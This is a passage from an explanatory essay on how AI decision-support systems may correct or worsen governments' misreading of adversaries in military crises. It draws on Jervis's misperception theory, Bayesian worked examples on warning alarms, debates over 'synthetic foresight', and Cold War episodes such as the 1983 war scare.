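# Human and machine judgement in military crises: when the combination causes or corrects misreading of an adversary

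## What misperception in a crisis is and where machines enter the decision

In the study of international conflict, a misperception is a judgement of an adversary's intentions, capabilities or resolve (how much loss and risk it will accept rather than give way) that differs from the facts. Governments in a crisis have to judge these within days or hours, from incomplete evidence that the adversary may have arranged to deceive them. A wrong judgement can lead to a war that neither side wanted, or leave a government unprepared for one that its adversary had planned.

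Much of the analysis behind such judgements now runs through AI decision-support systems, which sort data and make estimates or recommendations but leave the decision to people. The software may catch an error that a tired analyst has missed, but it may also introduce new errors or make an analyst more confident in a mistake already made. Which of these happens depends partly on how people misread rivals when no machine is involved.

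### How people misread a rival

Scholars usually start from political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) had already outlined its core ideas in fourteen hypotheses. The most basic is that decision-makers fit incoming information to the beliefs they already hold. Jervis drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the altered cards and might at first mistake them for ordinary ones. Existing beliefs have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous and the person is confident, and evidence about a foreign government's intentions is nearly always ambiguous.

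Jervis did not think this habit was irrational. A scientist who dropped a good theory after every stray measurement would get nowhere, and neither would an official who revised his view of a rival with every telegram. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but both men fitted ambiguous news into the view they already had, so open-mindedness alone does not show whose judgement is accurate. Jervis did think that people more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too soon. He also thought that contrary facts are easy to explain away when they arrive one at a time, but may force a rethink when they arrive together.

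People also tend to see a rival as more centralised, disciplined and deliberate than it is. They see the finished policy but not the quarrels, muddles and ignored instructions behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa acted provocatively on their own initiative, and leaders in Washington and Berlin each assumed the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Similarly, people often assume that a harmful act was meant to cause harm. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful also tend to assume that everyone else knows it.

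Officials may extend this old habit to an adversary's machines. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, asked technology and regional experts to consider a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that officials who knew a rival was using AI would tend to assume that the system was designed to make a risky move, even though a malfunction could equally have caused it. This is informed conjecture from a workshop, which did not measure how often officials would make this assumption.

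### Hostility imagined and hostility missed

Misreadings of intentions run in two directions, and the cure for one makes the other worse.

A government may see hostility where there is none, or much more than there is. It answers with threats or new weapons. The rival, frightened or angered, does the same, and the government takes this as proof that it was right. Scholars call this the spiral model. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on Jervis's 1976 book, adds that each side tends to conclude that its last punishment was too mild. Spirals are one route to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts intensify a conflict by affecting the rival in ways nobody foresaw. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives the example of Korea in 1950. As American troops moved towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, Secretary of State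 Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still saw no reason for it to have been alarmed and attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

The opposite mistake is to miss hostility that is real, and then deterrence may fail. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes deterrence as convincing a rival that the expected punishment for an act outweighs its expected value. Suppose the rival puts the gain at V, the punishment at C, and the chance of punishment at p. It holds back when p × C is greater than V. All three numbers are the rival's own estimates, so a threat that seems overwhelming to the government making it may seem weak to the rival. Governments try to change those estimates with signals, which are acts or statements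 meant to tell a rival about their intentions or resolve. A government that mistakes an aggressor for a reasonable neighbour offers concessions, which the aggressor reads as weakness. When the government later threatens to fight, the aggressor may not believe it. Hitler, for example, doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight.

The same reasoning applies to deterring hostile acts short of armed conflict, such as cyber intrusion, sabotage or harassment at sea, where the signs can be even harder to read. Hersman, Younis and colleagues point out in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that spying on a computer network takes techniques that closely resemble those for attacking it, so a victim who finds an intruder has to guess the intruder's purpose.

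Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He acknowledged that the record behind this view is lopsided, since historians study conflicts far more than quiet relationships. Little is known about how accurately governments see each other when nothing goes wrong. A tendency towards suspicion would not necessarily be foolish, because leaders may judge that an unnecessary arms race does less harm than trusting an aggressor.

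The governments involved also find it hard to tell the two situations apart. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s and ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor, which looks like a spiral. Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Officials who argue over whether to be firm or conciliatory are usually disagreeing about what a particular government wants.

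### Why intentions are harder to observe than capabilities

An analyst can count the warships in a satellite photograph of a harbour but cannot see what the government that owns them means to do. Jervis took a state's intentions to be how it feels it would act across a wide range of future situations. Leaders often do not know this about themselves until the situation arrives, and they may also lie. He cites a historian's remark that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had known that London was reading them, he could have written them to mislead, so they would have proved nothing. Even decades later, with every archive open, historians may be unable to settle what a state intended, as with Germany before 1914, which they still argue about.

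Governments do not always judge capabilities better than intentions. The historian Ernest May, whom Jervis cites, argued that before 1914 they judged capabilities worse, and the governments that went to war that summer expected it to be short. Governments can count ships and guns in peacetime, but they only learn how well these perform in combat once a war begins.

People infer an adversary's intentions from things they can observe, but they differ in what they look at. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Her findings best fit the view that intelligence agencies rely on what they know about a rival's weapons, while political leaders give more weight to vivid impressions, especially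 from meeting their counterparts. She did not assess who was right, so her study gives no basis for preferring either kind of evidence. Software that works from satellite images and ship tracks starts with the same kind of evidence as the agencies, so it too has to infer what a state wants from what its fleet can do.

### Three kinds of machine input

In an invented case, a state and its rival claim the same small island. One night, nine of the rival's ships, including two landing ships, leave port and head roughly towards the island. Sixty nautical miles out, they switch off the transponders that broadcast their positions. They might be on an exercise, making a show of force, or about to land troops.

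The oldest kind of software would handle this with fixed rules and indicator counts. A rule might raise an alert whenever more than five naval vessels go silent within a hundred miles of the island. An indicator count might list twelve signs of a coming attack (leave cancelled, fuel moved forward, hospitals cleared) and raise the alert level when seven are present. Anyone can check how such a system reached its result. Its weakness is that people choose the signs and thresholds beforehand, based on what they already believe about the rival.

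Statistical classifiers and forecasts learn from examples instead. Engineers train a program on thousands of past ship tracks, each labelled as routine or not, and it estimates the chance that a new track is not routine, perhaps 70 per cent. The program can raise a false alarm, which is a warning of something that is not happening, or it can miss, which means giving no warning of something that is. Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. How likely an alert is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs overall.

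*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military decision-support systems, explains why these programs do worse on some questions than on others. A program trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston will not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A crisis may also differ from the training data, since it is by definition not routine. Some uncertainty remains however much data there is. A thousand coin tosses will show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next, and Probasco and colleagues say that an enemy's next move is uncertain in the same way.

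Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An analyst could give one the night's reports on the nine ships and ask for a summary, a list of possible explanations, or the case against the favoured explanation. Their characteristic fault is hallucination, which means presenting a false statement as fact. Probasco and colleagues worried more about the range of tasks a single system could perform. In early demonstrations, companies showed one assistant identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence, proposing courses of action and sending orders to an unmanned vehicle. If its makers have tested it on only some of those tasks, users cannot easily tell which.

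### One report, from sensor to decision

The first step is collection, in which an officer decides which waters to watch and whether the nine ships justify sending a drone for a closer look. Software can pick hulls out of satellite images and flag the silent transponders. Probasco and colleagues found governments and companies proposing AI for spotting odd ship movements, among other uses. The rival will interpret the surveillance itself. Hersman and colleagues argue that a state which discovers a surveillance aircraft near its forces may be unable to tell whether it is there to watch or to guide an attack, and may think it less risky to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, and the United States reportedly planned strikes in return, which the president called off at the last minute.

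The analyst then has to explain the movement, and prior belief has the most influence at this point. In 1940 British and Norwegian observers detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well, and the invasion followed. Jervis thought the observers were too confident, since the two routes had not yet diverged, but he did not call their reading foolish. The course of the nine ships in the invented case also fits more than one explanation so far. A classifier can compare their track with earlier exercises, and a language model can write out the rival explanations, but if no sensor has recorded the fact that would distinguish between them, neither can supply it.

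The analyst then writes an estimate of what is probably happening and how sure anyone can be, following analytic tradecraft, the working methods and standards by which intelligence analysts reach, test and express judgements. A language model may draft or shorten the text. A hallucinated detail is particularly damaging here, because a minister who reads that troops were seen boarding landing ships will probably not ask to see the photograph. Accurate wording can also mislead. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage, which was his main worry.

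Military planners and diplomats turn the estimate into options, such as waiting, protesting, sending a patrol ship or putting forces on alert. Each of these is also a signal, so they have to guess how the rival will read it. Software can propose courses of action and estimate their results, though there is little evidence that it estimates results well. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few combat models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Chivvis and Kavanagh offered experts an imaginary software assistant of this kind in a workshop that loosely resembled a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. The experts wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did before they would trust it. It gave them one more source of advice to consider, and checking it took time.

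The decision belongs to a political leader, who by now may have a single page and a figure of 70 per cent. Two opposite habits affect how leaders treat that figure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Researchers have looked for both in survey experiments. A leader with automation bias orders the alert because the number is high, while one with algorithm aversion disregards the number, perhaps because the rival's president seemed sincere at their last meeting. Neither has asked what the 70 per cent refers to. It was the chance that the voyage was not routine, and the classifier had produced no figure for a landing.

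## Theory: why machine analysis might correct or worsen a misreading

Scholars disagree about whether machine analysis will make misperception rarer or more common. Most of their arguments rest on general theories of decision-making, on past crises in which no such software existed, or on invented crises. Some of the disagreement is about how far a warning should change someone's mind, which can be calculated.

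### The case for correction

The simplest argument for machine analysis is that governments misread rivals because they know too little, and software lets them know more. A team of analysts might read a few hundred reports in a night, while a program can search many thousands. Software may also save time. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide.

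Better information about a state's own forces might also help. The political scientist Benjamin Zala points out that anomaly-detection software can make a state more confident that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, which gives it less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning. He is warier of AI in the warning system itself, and recommends strict limits on what officials use its data for. His brief appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection from an Australian National University research project.

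But people do not always use extra information well. A chapter by Richards Heuer of the CIA, published by the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes an experiment in which thirty-two psychologists read a case file in sections and, after each one, answered the same 25 questions about the subject's personality. Their confidence rose strongly as they read, but their accuracy hardly changed. Heuer also cites research in which medical students who stressed thorough collection of information, rather than forming and testing hypotheses, made less accurate diagnoses than average. None of these people had a machine to help them, but a leader who receives forty reports instead of ten is in much the same position. The extra reports help only if they fit one explanation better than another. Otherwise, the leader may just become surer of the same mistake.

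In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2024), which they summarise in Erskine's collection, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue more ambitiously that software could make "security dilemma sensibility" more common among leaders. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe. Leaders show this sensibility when they are open to the possibility that a rival is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have helped to cause that fear. Acheson showed none over Korea in 1950. Holmes and Wheeler think software could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts overlook, and by offering a view unaffected by anger or fear. An analyst might, for example, ask a language model to describe the last fortnight as the rival's general staff would have seen it.

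They test the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. They also caution that software cannot build trust between two leaders as a meeting can, and that leaders who rely on software too much may neglect diplomacy.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* draws the opposite conclusion from the same two crises. It argues that a system trained on the doctrine of the day might have chosen to launch nuclear weapons where people had the sense not to. The machine it imagines makes the decision itself, whereas Holmes and Wheeler's advises the people who do. But the argument still exposes a weakness in the idea of detached analysis, because a program that feels no fear can repeat the assumptions of the frightened people who wrote its training material.

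Empathy is also the wrong remedy when the adversary really is hostile. A persuasive account of Germany's grievances would not have improved Chamberlain's judgement in 1938. Holmes and Wheeler sensibly ask leaders only to consider that an adversary may be acting out of fear, but someone still has to judge how likely that is.

### Cheaper prediction and the judgement it needs

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide that work between machine and human. In *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), they argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), compares this to people buying more butter when bread gets cheaper.

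Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, whether about the future or about what is in a blurred photograph. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. The classifier's 70 per cent for the nine ships is a prediction. Deciding how much worse it would be to ignore a real landing than to call out the troops for nothing is a judgement, which more ship-tracking data cannot settle.

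Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the goals are clear. Supply and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep the advantage. Where goals are clear but data are sparse, automation is risky because a machine will act on bad predictions to meet its goal. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but need difficult judgements, so people have to work with machines and put a lot of effort into guiding and checking them.

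Reading a rival's intentions does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because data on what its ships do are plentiful but there are very few examples of what its leaders did next in a comparable crisis. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI did well where companies had abundant data, many chances to train and a legal order to work within. Wars are rare, confused and lawless, so AI's success in business is weak evidence that it will succeed in war.

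Language models have weakened part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument since it was made. They can take on a new task without thousands of labelled examples, and can discuss what a government ought to value as readily as what a rival might do. But evidence about intentions is still scarce, because a plan that a rival's leader has told nobody about is not in any training text. And being able to discuss values fluently does not give a program the authority to choose between them.

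### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system catches 90 per cent of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. The 90 per cent is the share of real preparations that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that come from real preparations, so an alarm this week does not by itself mean that an attack is about 90 per cent likely.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, also needs the base rate. Say the rival prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000. In 100,000 weeks there would be 100 weeks of preparation, and the system would catch 90 of them. In the other 99,900 weeks it would give 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms would be real, or about 1.8 per cent. Written as a formula:

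P(preparations | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

The sum is quicker to do with odds. An alarm is 18 times as likely in a week of preparations as in a quiet week (0.90 divided by 0.05), so each alarm multiplies the odds of preparations by 18. The odds start at 1 to 999, and one alarm raises them to 18 to 999. If a second system of the same quality also sounds an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 324 to 999, a chance of about 24 per cent. The errors are independent if, once we know what the rival is really doing, learning that one system is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong.

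If the other system merely repeats the first one's data, its alarm was certain to follow and adds nothing, so the chance that the preparations are real stays at 1.8 per cent. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If the other system still catches 90 per cent of real preparations but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms raise the chance to only about 3 per cent.

| Evidence | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
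|---|---|---|
| No alarm from one system | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| One alarm | 1.8% | 67% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 24% | 97% |
| Two alarms, the second repeating the first's data | 1.8% | 67% |

The United States seeks this independence in early warning by using different kinds of sensor. According to an article in War on the Rocks, satellites and radars must both confirm and track a missile. Something that fools a satellite, such as sunlight on cloud, is unlikely to fool a radar at the same time. Political intelligence has fewer such safeguards. Three reports that a rival's president has decided on war may all come from one official, and a language model that summarises them as "multiple sources" wrongly presents them as independent confirmation.

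The right-hand column of the table shows how much depends on the base rate. In a tense period when the rival prepares an attack in one week out of ten, a single alarm implies about a 67 per cent chance that an attack is being prepared. But nobody can look up the base rate for a particular crisis. It is a judgement about the rival's intentions, and often the very thing that officials are arguing about. One official thinks the rival is basically peaceful and starts from 1 in 1,000, while another thinks it is aggressive and starts from 1 in 10. They can see the same alarm, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still reach estimates of 1.8 and 67 per cent, so good software does not settle their disagreement. Officials may also count evidence twice. If they raised their estimate to 1 in 10 because of some troop movements, and the same movements set off the alarm, the 67 per cent is too high.

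A leader who knows the correct probability of attack still has to decide what to do, which requires judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. At 1.8 per cent, a precaution is worth taking only if going without it before a real attack would do at least 55 times as much harm as taking it needlessly. An extra reconnaissance flight may well be worth it. Dispersing nuclear-capable bombers may not be, because the rival will see them move, and dispersing them needlessly could start the crisis it was meant to guard against. With two independent alarms, the required ratio falls to about 3.

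### Synthetic foresight

In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen makes the most detailed case that machines will make misreadings worse. Johnson distinguishes forecasting, which means estimating how likely an event is, from foresight, which means imagining possible futures to prepare people for surprises. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or simulations, can blur the two by attaching a percentage to a vivid story. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and fears that officials will treat the story as a prediction when they should use it to imagine more possibilities.

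Johnson's argument is theoretical. He illustrates it with two fictional crises, which he developed with the help of ChatGPT and other language models and does not offer as predictions. He accepts that systems designed differently, in different institutions, might encourage restraint. In an earlier essay, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023), he described his arguments about nuclear escalation as "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence. He thinks synthetic foresight could do harm in three ways.

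#### Unlikely escalation comes to seem normal

Intelligence analysts have traditionally been reluctant to predict improbable disasters, because such predictions usually turn out wrong and can hurt their reputations. Software doesn't have this constraint and can generate such predictions repeatedly. Johnson imagines a model that keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan. Planners who see that response often enough may start to treat it as a normal possibility and include it in their plans, however unlikely it is.

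Simulations of nuclear war are already part of policy debate. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, published AI simulations based on an exercise in which fifteen academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts had played out a war over Taiwan. It concluded that such a conflict could grow into a limited nuclear war, and that using nuclear weapons in the region would not automatically lead to uncontrolled escalation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published that August, Heritage analyst Robert Peters (2026) urged the US Department of War to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but warned against reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

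Leo Keay, who runs simulations of this kind, defends them in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He says their purpose is to map possible paths, and that running hundreds exposes assumptions that a few human exercises would leave hidden. Nuclear use in his simulations mostly stayed limited, and stalemate was more common than victory. Johnson himself recommended simulation in 2023 as a way to challenge conventional wisdom, so the two disagree less about simulation than about how officials will use it.

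Keay also reports that human exercises and political-military analysis reached similar conclusions about when leaders would resort to nuclear weapons, and takes this as support. But he had supplied the model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. Heritage likewise built its simulations on the findings of its exercise. In both cases the machine analysis partly repeats the human evidence it was given, so the agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

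*Mind Wide Open*, an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes an experiment in which Philip Tetlock had political experts work through many possible futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy. The exercise tended to inflate their estimates, so that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. This partly supports Johnson's view that imagining a war makes it seem more likely. But imagining peace should make it seem more likely too, so software would make war in particular seem more likely only if it produced too many war scenarios. Johnson thinks it will, because scholars write far more about conflicts than about crises that ended peacefully.

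Even then, leaders can think a nuclear war is possible without being willing to start one. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war, and found that they chose not to launch. They had rehearsed the idea without becoming readier to act on it, though only in occasional exercises, not with a program running all day. There is therefore some support for the first half of Johnson's mechanism, that simulated wars become familiar and seem more likely, but none so far for the claim that leaders then take greater risks.

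#### Ambiguous acts get a hostile label

Johnson also fears that software will turn an ambiguous act into a confident finding of hostile intent. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran hit an American base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties, and analysts understood this as restraint. Johnson suggests that a generative system might have classified it simply as aggression, but this is conjecture because he did not test such a system on the case. A language model given the same background information as the analysts might have reached the same conclusion.

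In one of his fictional crises, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82 per cent probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer points out that the Chinese activity could be a drill or a show of force, but the admiral in charge feels he cannot risk another Pearl Harbor and raises the alert. Nobody asks about the base rate. If Starfire's evidence were as strong as one alarm in the worked example, it could reach 82 per cent only by starting from about 20 per cent, an extraordinarily high chance of war to assume for any four days. An officer who asked for that starting figure would have had a specific number to challenge.

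People labelled ambiguous acts hostile long before computers, as American and German officials did over Samoa, so the fair comparison is between officers with Starfire and the same officers without it. The story also assumes that the admiral would defer to the machine. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop slowed down to question their imaginary assistant, though they were under no threat of attack. The design of the output probably matters as well. A screen that reads "hostile intent, high confidence" encourages officers to agree, whereas one that lists three explanations, with the evidence that would distinguish them, shows a doubtful officer what to check.

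#### Simulated futures shape what both sides do

In the rest of the story, American forces disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Chinese commanders interpret this as preparation for an attack on their leadership, and their own software puts the chance of an American strike at 91 per cent. China readies its missile brigades. Starfire counts this as confirming evidence and raises its estimate to 95 per cent. Johnson calls this a synthetic feedback loop.

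This is the spiral model with computers added. To raise its estimate from 82 to 95 per cent, Starfire must have assumed that China was about four times as likely to mobilise if it had been planning to strike all along as if it had not. But China would also have mobilised without such a plan once it saw the American bombers disperse, so the mobilisation was weak evidence and the estimate should have barely moved.

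Holmes and Wheeler hope that software will help leaders allow for the effect of their own side's actions, but Starfire failed to do this. Engineers could in principle give a system a record of its own side's movements and have it estimate how a frightened rival would react. Doing this well would require good data on how frightened rivals behave, which are scarce. Secrecy may also make it difficult, if the people who run the warning system do not know everything that their own submarines and hackers are doing.

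Johnson's loop also depends on speed, because both sides act before anyone has time to talk. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will always speed things up. They expect more arguments inside governments over what the predictions mean, and conflicts that drag on without a clear result. A slower crisis would leave more time for a telephone call, though it would not by itself correct Starfire's mistake.

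### When two judgements are better than one

A human and a machine together can beat either alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the question is whether the rival is preparing an attack. The machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the analyst in 20, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in only 2 cases, so at least one is right in the other 98.

The leader must still work out whether the analyst or the machine is right when they disagree, which happens in 26 of the 100 cases. The machine is right in 18 of those. A leader who always follows the machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and gains nothing from the analyst. One who tosses a coin whenever they disagree is wrong in 15, which is worse than using the machine alone. The analyst improves the result only if the leader picks the right side in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements. Laboratory studies have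 since measured how people and machines perform together in practice.

Suppose the analyst is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, and in ten others. Even perfect choices between their answers would then be no more accurate than the machine alone. They would correct the analyst's ten additional errors, but so would using the machine's answer every time, and where both are wrong there is no correct answer to choose.

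Combining human and machine judgement can therefore correct a misreading if their errors differ and someone can tell which judgement to trust. Their errors are more likely to differ if they rely on different evidence. When a Soviet warning system reported a few American missiles in 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted it because, as the Stanley Center recounts, he knew that a real strike would involve a great many. That knowledge did not come from the satellites. An analyst who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer is also more likely to make different mistakes from the machine than one who starts with its answer and looks for problems. Adding more machines may not help much. Johnson warns that several AI systems may agree because they work alike, in which case their agreement would add no new evidence.

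It is harder to know whether to trust the human or the machine in a crisis than in most work. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether the computer was right, but an officer watching for a surprise attack may never see one in a whole career. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether the machine's estimate of 70 per cent is more reliable than the officer's doubts. Officials can sometimes check the evidence by looking at the picture in which the software found landing ships, but they cannot check a claim about intentions that way.

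### A rival who adapts

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the adversary's behaviour does not depend on what the analyst thinks. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) summarises Heuer's distinction between the uncertainty inherent in a complicated situation and the uncertainty an adversary creates through secrecy and deception. More data and better statistics can reduce the inherent uncertainty, but an adversary who knows about them can use them to create more uncertainty of the second kind.

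The computer scientist David Parnas saw the problem in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted software that could direct a defence against nuclear missiles. Lindsay recounts that Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published his objections. No one could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. The programmers also had to assume what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change some of those features on the day of battle. Software that learns from examples has the same weakness, because its examples predate the enemy's changes. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to respond to good machine prediction by adopting new tactics, pursuing unexpected aims or planting false data for the software to learn from.

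Some adaptation hardly counts as deception. If a rival learns that a program raises an alert when more than five naval vessels go silent near the island, it can send five, or hide its preparations inside a routine exercise. Suppose this cuts the system's catch rate from 90 to 30 per cent in a tense period when the base rate is 1 in 10. The probability that an alarm reflects real preparations then falls from 67 to 40 per cent. The effect is worse when there is no alarm. The probability of preparations in a week without one rises from 1.2 to 7.6 per cent, but officials who do not know about the disguise will go on believing the old figure.

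A rival can also hold frequent exercises to get officials to ignore the system's alarms. If the exercises raise the false-alarm rate from 5 to 30 per cent, an alarm means only a 25 per cent chance that the rival is really preparing to attack, even if the system still detects nine in ten real preparations. Officials may then reasonably start to ignore it.

Deception most undermines the assumption that sources are independent. In 1944 the Allies used false radio traffic, dummy equipment and double agents to convince German intelligence that the main landing in France would come near Calais. These all came from the same plan, but to the Germans they looked like separate sources that confirmed one another. Software that combines many kinds of data could have been fooled in the same way, and might have reported a very high probability that the main landing would come near Calais.

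Deceivers need to know, or guess, what the other side is watching, and it is hard to fool a satellite, a radio receiver and a spy at once. Each extra sensor gives them another chance to make a mistake, which a program that looks for contradictions between sources may detect. Different tricks often fool people and machines, which is a good reason to use both. A decoy that fools an image classifier may look absurd to a person, and a false story that matches an analyst's expectations may conflict with ship-tracking data. But a deceiver who knows what the leader already believes may not need to fool either the analyst or the machine very thoroughly, because the leader will choose whichever report agrees with that belief.

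## Computer warnings and estimates in Cold War crises

During the Cold War, officials sometimes had to decide, in some cases within minutes, whether to trust a computer's output. Records of four episodes between 1979 and 1988 are detailed enough to compare that output with what people already believed, and to trace how people checked it and what happened next.

Historians know these episodes because they ended in disaster or nearly did. They are useful for tracing how an error starts and spreads, but they cannot show how often errors occur. Estimating that would require counting all warnings, including those that an officer quickly dismissed and nobody wrote about.

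The record also makes human doubt look more reliable than it is. No country has launched a nuclear attack since early-warning systems came into use, so every officer who dismissed a warning of one was right. In conventional war, such a dismissal has been wrong. On 7 December 1941 an American radar station in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, but a lieutenant who was expecting American bombers told the operators not to worry.

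### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began watching for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, as the historian Benjamin Fischer recounts in his CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997). The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a long-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, says that RYAN included a computer model, which a special KGB unit used to measure the balance of power and to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model's estimate of Soviet power by 1984 was 45 per cent of American power.

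That figure measured strength, not whether Washington meant to attack. To treat it as a warning, Soviet leaders had to assume that the United States would strike first if its advantage grew large enough. They were ready to assume this because relations had worsened since the invasion of Afghanistan and President Reagan was building up American forces. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that threatened the Soviet leadership itself.

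RYAN also gave agents abroad a list of signs to look for. Officials who feared an attack chose the signs by imagining what one would involve. When agents reported some of these signs, Moscow took the reports as new evidence that the fear was justified. Some of the reports also went into the computer model. The KGB got funding for 300 new posts to do this monitoring, according to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. According to East German files, some officers may have worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" in the operation.

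No one in the circle asked how often each sign appears when no attack is coming. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November 1983. It suggested that a higher alert and tighter security at American bases might mean an imminent attack. But a truck bomb in Beirut had killed 241 American servicemen about two weeks earlier, which was reason enough to tighten security whether or not an attack was planned.

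The telegram, if it existed, arrived during Able Archer, an exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise was part of a larger series of manoeuvres that included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet bloc could check what NATO was doing through Rainer Rupp, an East German spy who worked at NATO headquarters. Rupp has said that he received an urgent message asking whether NATO was about to attack, and that his reply averted a catastrophe, but nobody has found proof of the message.

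Soviet forces in East Germany and Poland put their aircraft on heightened alert. Jones and colleagues, summarising the review, add that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them, and that all flights except intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided not to raise the Western alert, and the possible crisis passed. The advisory board thought he had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told officers like him that Soviet thinking about war might have changed.

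Historians still disagree about how close the danger was. The board concluded that Soviet leaders were truly afraid and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". Fischer also judged the fear to be closer to genuine than to propaganda. Most American analysts disagreed at the time. A CIA paper of December 1983, released by the National Security Archive, argued that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect war soon.

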